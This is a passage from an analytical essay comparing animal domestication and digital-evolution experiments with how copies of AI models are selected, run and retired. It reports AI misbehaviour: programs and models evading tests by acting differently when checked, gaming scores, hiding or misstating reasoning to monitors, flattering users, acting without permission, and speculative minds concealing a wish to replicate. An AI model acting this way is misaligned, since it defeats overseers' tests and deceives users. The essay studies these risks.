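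Broiler chickens, the kind people raise for meat, have also become somewhat dependent on humans. In 2025, the geneticist Kathryn Lord and colleagues proposed a scale of dependence on humans and used a broiler as their example of an animal too dependent to breed without human help. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, thought it peculiar that an animal could become too dependent to remain on the scale. A population that can't breed without human help lasts only as long as people keep breeding it.

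Wild bananas are full of hard seeds, which people disliked eating, so early farmers preferred plants with fewer of them. Most of the bananas people now eat have three sets of chromosomes instead of two, which makes them almost completely sterile. Growers can still multiply them without seeds, by cutting off and replanting the shoots that come up around the base or by growing plantlets from tissue in a laboratory.

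Exported bananas resemble a population of software copies, since nearly all belong to the Cavendish group, whose plants are close to genetically identical. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the export trade relied on another clone, Gros Michel, until a soil fungus devastated many plantations. Gros Michel makes no seed, so it could not evolve resistance by itself. Growers replaced it with Cavendish, which resisted that strain of the fungus. Demand for bananas stayed nearly steady, so the total number of plants recovered even though the Gros Michel lineage had collapsed.

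### Tame foxes

The best-known experiment on how selecting for docility affects other traits began in Novosibirsk in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, and later Lyudmila Trut, ran the experiment, which started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Researchers offered each growing pup food by hand, tried to stroke it, and scored its reaction. They bred only the tamest animals, usually no more than 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females, and ignored every other trait.

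According to Trut's 1999 *Early Canid Domestication*, 18 percent of fox pups in the tenth generation were classed as "elite", meaning they whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. The figure was 35 percent in the twentieth generation and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations. Some foxes also had floppy ears, white patches or curled tails.

Their reproduction changed as well. Wild foxes mate once a year, in late winter. The tame foxes reached sexual maturity about a month earlier than other farm foxes, had roughly one more pup per litter, and had a longer mating season. A few vixens mated outside the season or twice in a year, but none of the pups from those extra matings survived to adulthood.

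The tame foxes became slightly more fertile, though nobody selected them for fertility. This correlated response counts against the assumption that breeding for obedience also weakens reproduction. But fertility is a physical capacity, and the experiment did not measure whether tame foxes were more eager to mate.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord and colleagues, 2020) challenged the standard reading of Belyaev's experiment. The Russian foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, mainly on Prince Edward Island, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from those farms show tame foxes with white patches decades before Belyaev began. So the experiment did not start with wild animals, and some of the traits famous as its by-products were already present.

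The criticism weakens the story of wolves turning into dogs more than the evidence on selection. Tameness rose under selection regardless of where the founders came from, and unselected foxes from the same farm stock did not change in the same way. The evidence that selection for tameness produced the other traits as by-products is weaker. If only a few dozen males founded the line, and one especially tame fox carried a gene for white patches, the patches could have spread with its descendants by chance. Decades on fur farms had also already favoured foxes that would breed in a cage, so the founders may have been unusually ready to become more fertile.

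Breeding hens for high egg output has also unintentionally favoured smaller brains, according to research by Mehlhorn and Petow cited in *Investigation of structural and neurobiochemical differences in brains*. Darwin called this kind of side effect unconscious selection. He thought it might have changed domestic breeds more than deliberate selection had, because no set goal limited it (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026, *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance*).

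### Animals and crops that breed without permission

Among household animals, cats are the main exception to owners' control over breeding, since most choose their own mates. People in many countries now sterilise most of their pets, and the biologist John Bradshaw has suggested that this could make cats less friendly over time. Suppose a town has 900 pet cats, nine in ten of them sterilised, and 100 wary strays, all fertile. Only 90 pets can breed, so strays make up more than half of the breeding cats but only a tenth of all cats. Sterilising pets therefore shifts breeding towards the cats that owners don't control. The same could happen with digital minds if owners stopped their own copies from replicating while a few escaped copies carried on.

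Predators can still limit the numbers of animals that escape. Spengler and Oliveira write that Spengler often saw feral cats deep in the forests of upstate New York as a child, but the cats are now rare there because coyotes have returned. They add that feral horses survive where people have wiped out the large predators.

Feral pigs have been more successful. The United States has more than 6 million, descended from escaped farm pigs and from wild boar that people released for hunting. Wildlife managers commonly estimate that they have to remove around 70 percent of a population every year just to stop it growing. But demand helped here too, because hunters trucked live pigs to new areas to hunt them. The number of pigs alone therefore doesn't show how much of their growth came from fertility and how much from hunters' demand.

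Weedy rice shows that a crop can recover an ability that breeders removed. Wild rice drops its grain when ripe, which spreads the seed but ruins the harvest, so early farmers favoured plants that held on to it. Weedy rice, which descends largely from cultivated varieties and has evolved several times in different parts of the world, drops its grain again. Most American weedy rice still carries the main mutation that made cultivated rice hold its grain, so it must have regained the ability to drop it through changes elsewhere in its genome. Farmers have tried to get rid of weedy rice for generations, but they spread it by accident when they sow contaminated seed.

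### How fast lost traits return

Pigs that escaped from farms could reproduce without human help right away, because farmers had always relied on sows to come into heat, give birth and nurse. More generally, escaped animals still have the abilities that their owners kept using.

The fate of escaped Leghorns is harder to predict. A flock in which no hen sits on her eggs would die out within a generation if it escaped alone, unless a rare mutation restored the behavior. But in the Edinburgh crosses, the share of broody hens rose from 0 to 97 percent in one generation, after a single mating with a breed that had kept the trait. Interbreeding may have similarly helped the feral chickens of Kauai in Hawaii, which hatch and raise their own chicks. They descend from a mixture of domestic birds and junglefowl that Polynesian settlers brought.

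Weedy rice regained wild traits through new mutations or crossing with wild relatives, and through many generations of selection in the field. Sterile bananas have almost no way to produce seed again, though an abandoned plant can keep sending up shoots for years. Maize, whose husks hold the kernels so tightly that they rarely scatter, has never become a widespread weed.

Domestication offers lasting protection only if the whole species and its close relatives have lost the ability to survive and reproduce without owners. Digital minds would have more ways to regain that ability. Developers might combine parts of different models or train a docile model on the outputs of a less docile one, and anyone with an old file could restart a discarded version. But an escaped digital mind that couldn't pay for a computer would probably not survive, much like a Leghorn chicken in a forest.

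### Where the comparison breaks down

Livestock are evidence about only one arrangement for copying minds, in which the owner alone decides. A cow cannot refuse to breed until her calf is guaranteed a better life, as Hanson's lawyer can, or save money to raise more calves than the farmer wants. Where digital minds can own property or make contracts, owners will have less power than the history of farm animals suggests.

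Animals also cannot work out what their breeders are looking for. A hen does not know that the farmer gets rid of broody hens, so she does not hide her urge to sit on eggs. A digital mind that understood what it was being tested for could hide its wish to replicate. AI systems might also help to design their offspring, which animals do not do.

Animals' urges also differ from a desire to replicate. Animals want to mate or sit on eggs, and descendants normally follow. Breeders can satisfy or block these urges without affecting the number of offspring. The Silkies in the experiment, for example, sat contentedly on hard-boiled eggs. A mind that wanted more copies of itself to exist would care about the outcome, so nobody could satisfy it with a substitute without deceiving it.

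Owner demand looks more important for AI systems than for animals because AI systems have no wild ancestors from which to inherit an urge to reproduce. Natural selection gave the ancestors of every domesticated species strong reproductive urges, and many of those urges have survived thousands of years of breeding. An AI system's owners would have no such urge to breed out unless training happened to give the system a wish to replicate. Brain emulations fall in between, since the people whose brains were scanned would have inherited feelings about sex and children, but not about being copied.

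## Experiments with digital organisms and AI agents

Software experiments can start with programs that lack the urges farm animals inherited from wild ancestors. Researchers write the ancestor program, decide who controls copying, and follow the results for thousands of generations. They have run such experiments with small self-copying programs since around 1990, and more recently with language model agents.

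### Copying with no task

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, the programs' only task was to copy themselves. The first program was 80 instructions long and contained only the code for self-replication, according to a description from the festival Ars Electronica. It calculated its size and position in the computer's memory, then copied itself to another location one instruction at a time. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, Ray's system divided computer time equally among the programs. A routine called the reaper deleted the oldest programs, or those that had made the most errors, so that new ones always had room.

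Mutations soon produced parasites only 45 instructions long, which had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Shorter programs take less time to copy, so with equal computer time a parasite could make up to about 1.8 copies for each one the ancestor made. But parasites needed hosts to multiply, so they became scarce whenever hosts did. Some hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to copy themselves using the parasites' computer time.

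Nobody paid for useful work in Tierra, so selection favoured programs that needed the least computation to copy themselves. Digital minds running on stolen hardware could face similar selection if their copies varied. They would tend to lose skills that only buyers value and keep those that help them find more hardware.

Tierra's programs had no preferences, so a wish to replicate can't explain their spread. They copied themselves because Ray had written an ancestor that did. The available memory limited how many could exist, and once it was full, faster copying changed only which programs occupied it.

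### Processor time as pay

In 1993, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida, in which programs also copy themselves but can earn extra processor time by completing tasks such as adding two numbers. Researchers choose the tasks and rewards, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains, and programs with more processor time copy themselves faster. Among laboratory systems, Avida most closely resembles a mind whose running time depends on its usefulness.

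*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a standard set-up in which a single program of 100 instructions starts on a 60-by-60 grid. About 15 of its instructions do the copying, and the rest do nothing until mutations change them. Each new copy lands on one of the eight squares around its parent and replaces any program already there, so the population cannot exceed 3,600. Programs speed up their copying mainly by earning more processor time.

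Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how complicated abilities evolve. They rewarded programs for performing nine logic functions, which the programs had to build from a single operation called NAND. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* ranks such functions by the smallest number of NAND operations they need, which is one for NOT, two for AND and three for OR. The hardest, EQU, checks whether two binary numbers have the same digit in each position, and needs five.

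Performing the easiest functions doubled a program's processor speed, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but it never evolved in another 50 where it was the only function rewarded. Programs evolved EQU by combining parts that had already brought them rewards, though some of the mutations involved were harmful when they first appeared.

Rewards this large can matter far more than efficient copying. If copying takes 400 processor steps and performing EQU adds 50, a program that performs EQU and runs 32 times as fast makes about 28 copies in the time an ordinary program makes one. A program that halves its copying time but does no useful work makes two.

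A program that both did useful work and copied itself would make about 51 copies, so rewarding useful work does not select against a drive to copy. In Avida, a program that earned the reward but never copied itself would leave no descendants, however useful it was, whereas an owner might copy it more than any other program. Avida therefore resembles an economy in which minds own themselves and spend their pay on copies more than one in which owners decide which minds to copy. Usefulness spreads in both economies, but minds need to do their own copying only in the one where they own themselves.

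Owners' payments do not prevent theft of processor time either. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* added parasites that took part of a host's processor time. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same function, which favored hosts that switched to harder functions. Hosts evolved more complex abilities with parasites than without them.

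### Slow only under test

Ofria also discovered that selection by testing can go badly wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the case among 32 stories about evolving software that surprised researchers. Ofria was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, tested the mutant in isolation, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

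Copying rates stayed level for a while, then started to rise. Ofria had been using the same inputs in every test, so mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test, then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because some programs performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

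Ofria's programs beat the test without understanding it, because it differed from normal conditions in a way that mutations could exploit. A buyer who rejects every mind that makes unauthorised copies during a trial will keep both minds that never make them and minds that make them only outside trials.

Repeating a test helps catch behaviour that varies at random. A program that shows the behaviour half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent tests. One that shows it 1 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance, though it also gains much less from behaviour this rare. Repetition doesn't help if all ten tests share some feature that real use lacks.

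Buyers of exact copies are safer, because Ofria's result required a steady supply of mutants. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a model's file produces an exact copy, so a language model that replicates this way cannot evolve. But a developer who retrains a model each time it fails a test, and releases the first version that passes, also supplies variants and selects among them. Ofria's solution suggests that such a developer should keep monitoring copies after release and compare them with earlier versions. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would make this easier.

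### Copying decided by a score

Programs don't need to copy themselves if researchers use a formula to choose which ones to copy. Lehman and colleagues compare this with horse breeding. One of their examples is GenProg, which repairs faulty software by making variants and producing more offspring from those that pass more tests. When GenProg had to repair a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, a variant deleted the files containing the right answers, and every variant then received a perfect score. Programs spread by scoring well on the tests, whether or not they were useful to the people who wrote the tests.

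In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) bred AI agents that write software. Each agent combined a fixed language model with evolving code that gave it tools and ways of working. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high test scores and few working offspring. The parent studied records of its test performance, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code to produce a new agent.

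The success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The system did worse if the original agent wrote all the changes, or if only the latest agent could have offspring.

New agents entered the archive only if they ran and could still edit code, since otherwise they could not produce offspring. The researchers therefore selected for the ability to reproduce, but wanting offspring would have given an agent no advantage. Agents could not change the rule for choosing parents, and that rule made agents that already had many offspring less likely to be chosen again.

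In their April 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry counted the Darwin Gödel Machine among techniques that are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, because its agents improve their own coding ability as well as their scores. Boudry considers it breeding, because humans chose the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. Boudry is right that humans controlled the copying. The agents designed their own changes, which makes the results harder to predict, but they did not choose the parents.

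Later systems give agents more control over how they change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes successors called Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure could help with the problem in Harris's model, where a high-scoring system might design poor successors.

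Changing how offspring turn out is still different from deciding which agents have them. If agents could edit the rule for choosing parents, an agent that changed it to favour its own descendants would have more of them, and Boudry's argument would no longer apply.

### A market for prompts

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let payments determine which agents to copy. Each run had 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each task. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with an agent that used a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

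Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, mistakes carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. In a third version, nobody paid anything, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

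| | Fine for wrong answers | Charge per token | No payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per agent, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Final agents descended from the leading founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The payment rules explain these results without assuming that the agents wanted to be copied. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right more than 80 percent of the time to make a profit. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Prompts such as "Silence is mandatory" spread because they kept answers short. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, so selection for short answers also made accuracy collapse. Nobody told the agents how the market worked or whether their answers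 were right.

The results provide better evidence for the fall in accuracy than for the rise. Accuracy also seemed to drift upwards without payments, perhaps because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, although the researchers couldn't rule out chance. That drift may explain part of the increase to 94 percent, but the fall to 10 percent was in the opposite direction.

In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from one founder. A line in that founder's prompt about wanting to be copied could have spread to the whole population, unless rewriting removed it. The simulated buyers never checked the answers. Real customers would probably stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times in ten, so the result applies mainly to work that buyers can't or don't check.

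### Agents that pay their way

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala Network launched in December 2024, exposed AI agents to a real market. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied it through the agents' social media posts, public financial records and interviews with the developers. Each agent had a cryptocurrency wallet, launched its own meme coin (a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly to speculate) and used the proceeds to pay for its computer. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, a routine in the agent's software created offspring with slightly altered settings. Agents that did not reach the target by a deadline had to delete themselves.

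The second generation had two agents, the third six, the fourth four and the fifth one. By May 2025 all thirteen were gone, but the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The rule for reproduction had stayed the same, but births depended on whether people bought the coins. Hu and Rong found that online hype could matter more than the agents' own traits. Traders known as snipers also bought new coins the moment they launched, so the developers had to redesign the launches to protect later generations.

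The people who paid for these agents mostly wanted to profit from the coins and did not need the agents to do any work. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports a similar, wider pattern in which agents that maximise returns speculate in tokens instead of providing useful services. Owner demand can therefore support a population of agents that do nothing useful, although that population could disappear as soon as the fashion changes.

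Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, appeared to have preferences about their offspring. They started with identical code, but Adam posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its children, while Eve welcomed suggestions from people. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories of social media, and deny that it reflected conscious decisions or intrinsic intent. Tong then wrote different rules for the two lines of descendants. The agents' statements could affect what their offspring were like, but the number of offspring still depended on coin prices.

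The agents' independence was also limited. The developers kept a kill switch, and the social media platform X could suspend the accounts that the agents used to attract buyers. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held an agent's coins could vote on the characteristics and purpose of its children.

Few agents so far have shown that they can earn a living. *OpenLife* (2026) ran six agents with limited budgets in the open online world for about twelve weeks, and reported a first self-earned income as one of its main results. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents used up energy by generating text, larger models consistently used more energy than they gained, even after the researchers stopped charging them extra for their size. A more capable mind won't necessarily be able to pay for more copies, since it may also cost more to run.

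*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to build an agent that "lives for itself, not as a tool for humans". The developers ran it on a test network, where the currency has no real value, so it didn't have to find anyone willing to pay.

### Wish, imitation or rules

Unlike Spore.fun's agents, the language-model agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) could choose whether to reproduce. They lived in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares, where an agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still, and 150 to reproduce. Each food source gave 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt did not tell agents to survive or reproduce.

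When food was plentiful, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units, while some saved up more first. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this shows "intrinsic reproductive drives". They ran this test only with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, because unlimited population growth would have cost too much. In later runs they capped the population at 60. The people paying for the computers therefore still limited how many agents could exist.

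The set-up could have produced this growth even if the agents had no drive to reproduce. The prompt told agents they could reproduce, and the form they filled in at each step listed "reproduce" as one of six possible actions. An agent choosing at random would pick it about one time in six. With plenty of food and few deaths, that could be enough for exponential growth.

One sample response fits poorly with a strong wish to replicate. The agent had 343 units of energy, more than twice what it needed to reproduce, and only 24 agents were alive. It chose to stay where it was and noted that its reserves would support "potential future reproduction".

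Masumori and Ikegami, like Drexler, explain the behavior as imitation of human writing. Imitation would also explain why the prompt's wording mattered so much in another of their tests, which put two agents together with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 percent of trials, but in only 16.7 percent when the prompt added that GPT-4o was a player in a simulation game.

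That evidence is weaker than it looks. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials of each kind. If so, a difference as large as five attacks versus one would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

Imitation of human text can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because models that had probably learned from much of the same text behaved differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials and never attacked. When told to fetch treasure from across a deadly poison zone, GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed in all of them. Later training by developers may explain some of these differences.

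Researchers also build much of the biology they study into more recent simulations. *TerraLingua* (2026) tells agents how much energy and lifetime they have left, and some of its agents steal energy from each other. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) assigns eight agents to propose reproduction, which uses up food and tokens, and eight others to accept or refuse. The researchers didn't tell the agents how to behave, but agents in these roles can easily draw on what people have written about courtship and families.

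Researchers could better test for a wish to replicate by giving agents an ordinary paid job and access to a computer, without mentioning reproduction. They could then see whether the agents spent their earnings on copies that did not help with the job, and whether the agents still did so when copies became more expensive or the prompt described a different setting. Agents that only imitate stories about survival should stop buying copies when the setting no longer resembles those stories.

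## AI systems now in use: what decides how many copies run

Masumori and Ikegami limited the number of simulated agents to save money. Companies that offer AI models to the public also pay for every copy they run, but they operate on a much larger scale, and their customers cover much of the cost.

### From request to reply

A provider normally loads a model's files into the memory of a group of chips and keeps them there, ready for requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. The chips first process all the text of a request together and store the intermediate results in a cache. They then write the reply one token at a time, rereading the parameters and the cache for each one. After the last token, nothing keeps running for that user. If the user writes back,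 the software usually sends the whole conversation again, and a different rack may answer.

Reading 500 gigabytes of parameters to produce one token for one person would be wasteful, so each rack serves many people at once. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a rack's total output rises with the number of users up to about 870 if each request is 8,000 tokens long, and up to about 130 if each is 25,000 tokens long. If we count each conversation as a separate copy, as Shiller does, the rack runs about 870 copies in the first case and about 130 in the second, though it holds the parameters only once.

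The person who uses a copy often doesn't pay for it. In a 2026 post, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so about one user in 18 subscribed. Businesses supplied over 40 percent of revenue, and the company had begun to sell advertising. When chips are scarce, a provider can limit both free and paid use. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, developers took the limits on their use as a sign of such a shortage.

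Some copies now run for much longer than a single reply. In September 2026, OpenAI launched assistants called dots. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese roundup of the launch, explains that each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working when its user isn't watching. In the article's example, a competitor releases a rival product after working hours. The user phones the dot, which works overnight to revise the plans for a product launch.

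Many agents can also start more copies of a model to split up a task. The model then decides to make the copies and the customer pays for them, which none of the arrangements in Hanson's essay quite covers. The customer still chooses the task and can set a spending limit, and the extra copies stop when the work is done.

### Capacity, users and minds

OpenAI now has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

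Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used the supply of fast memory to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. If the agents used today's best models and never stopped, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A full week has about four times as many hours as a working week, so that implies roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

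None of these figures is a count of minds. A weekly user might send one message or a thousand. Capacity is the number of agents that chips could run if they did nothing else, but Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI hardware does other work, such as making online recommendations. Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. Millions of these agents would count as one mind if the model itself is the mind, or as none if current models have no minds.

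Whether all this capacity gets used depends on customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold, which pointed to a shortage. By October, Li and Bye were also considering a glut. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But at current prices, customers would have to spend $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year to use even a fifth of the projected hardware. If they spend less, providers will have to cut prices or leave chips idle.

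The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed in 2025 were forecasting minds with subjective experience, rather than sessions or users. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that such minds would exist by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Respondents also expected fast growth afterwards, with digital minds' combined capacity for welfare matching that of a billion humans within a decade of the first one. Because one mind with a very rich inner life could count for more than a human, that capacity doesn't show how many minds there would be. Respondents thought that whoever can train such a mind can also run it in huge numbers, which makes large AI developers the most likely mass producers.

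### Release and internal use

Customers can choose only among models that developers release. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the reason was the model's behavior. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

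Pressing on without permission shows too much initiative, the trait that seemed likely to make a digital mind both more useful and more inclined to copy itself. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model, partly for this reason. A developer's decision also takes effect much faster than the choices of customers, who shift gradually from one model to another. OpenAI's decision prevented every public copy of Astra at once.

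The case is evidence against Hendrycks's prediction that competition will force developers to release whatever sells, though Zeff describes it as rare. It also depended on the faults showing up in tests. Mills's (2026) Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some told Mills that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A release test that a model can recognise may let through the trait it was meant to stop, as Ofria's test for fast copying did.

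According to Mills's sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Employees are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

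A developer can run many copies of a model that it never releases to the public. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That pace can't last, since it would mean roughly 4,000-fold growth in a year, but it shows how much demand can come from inside a developer. The developer is then the owner, buyer and user, and outsiders can't see how many copies it runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, and how well people oversee those systems.

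Internal demand favours different traits from public demand. A company that uses its models to build the next generation needs skill at AI research much more than charm, so it will run more copies of whichever model does that research best. Those copies also gain some influence over their successors, which makes the situation closer to Harris's model of systems that design their own descendants.

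### Price, performance and downloads

Once a model is on the market, customers choose mainly by how well it does the job and what it costs. A business that buys access through a programming interface can often switch models by changing one line of code, and the old model's copies then stop getting requests from that business. Low prices especially attract everyday users. Epoch AI expected a chip shortage to push these users towards smaller, cheaper models while others paid more for the best ones.

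Cheap models also run in greater numbers because more copies fit on a chip. If providers split Li and Bye's projected hardware equally between the best models and the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, 92 to 98 percent of all the agents would run on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Selection for low cost can therefore determine what most copies are like, even if customers spend most of their money on better models.

Popular models are cheaper to run per user, because each read of the parameters serves many users at once. In Epoch AI's example, a rack serving 870 users produces about 58 times as much text as one serving ten. A provider can move an unpopular model to fewer chips, but Kimi K2.6, for example, would still need at least three just to hold its files. If demand falls far enough, the provider saves money by shutting the model down and sending its remaining users elsewhere. This favours a population with few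 lineages, as does the cost of training new ones.

Anyone who has an open-weight model's files, not just a provider, can keep it running for a single user if they pay for the hardware. Some American companies have chosen Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service assistant, and called the model very good, fast and cheap.

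Besides the ordinary reasons a buyer has for choosing an open-weight model, firms can customise it more freely than one that stays with its developer. Each firm that modifies a model starts a new branch of its lineage, which the original developer can't recall.

These branches are close behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at four months in June, and the group later estimated six to seven months for hacking and computer security skills. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A copy running without anyone's permission could use such skills to take over computers, though the test gives no evidence that the model would have a reason to.

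### When users reward flattery

Users sometimes reward a model for pleasing them even when it serves them badly, as Drexler feared. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised poor ideas and agreed with users' doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and published an account of what had gone wrong.

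During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users gave replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. It later concluded that this had weakened other rewards that kept flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it scored well on standard tests and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. User approval therefore favoured flattery twice, first by changing the model during training and again when OpenAI decided which version to copy.

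Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again.

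Users who return to a flattering model create demand for more copies of it, and a developer who measures success by return visits may not notice that flattery is the cause. The effect should be weaker where mistakes cost the buyer money, since a firm will eventually notice if its accounting assistant approves every expense. OpenAI's reversal also shows that obvious flattery can put people off, so selection by users probably favours flattery they don't recognise.

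### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested. Some had come to rely on GPT-4o as a friend or partner and found GPT-5 cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and this time went through with it despite more protests. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day by then. The earlier protests had kept it available for about six more months.

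This is the clearest case so far of users' attachment keeping a model running after its developer wanted to replace it. It could have happened without GPT-4o wanting to continue, just as a breed of dog can survive because its owners are devoted to it. But attachment protected the model only weakly once most users had moved on. Even 0.1 percent of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people, probably enough to keep several racks of servers busy, so the cost of running the model can't fully explain its retirement. OpenAI also faced lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had harmed vulnerable users, so the trait that made customers loyal may also have led to legal costs.

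A later model could stay in use longer if more people became attached to it, or if the people attached to it had more influence over its developer. This could happen without the model planning it, because if developers repeatedly give in to the most devoted users, models that inspire devotion will run for longer.

### Keeping the files

When a provider retires a model, it usually stops running the model but keeps the files. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the files of every model it had released, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expressed about its successors, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

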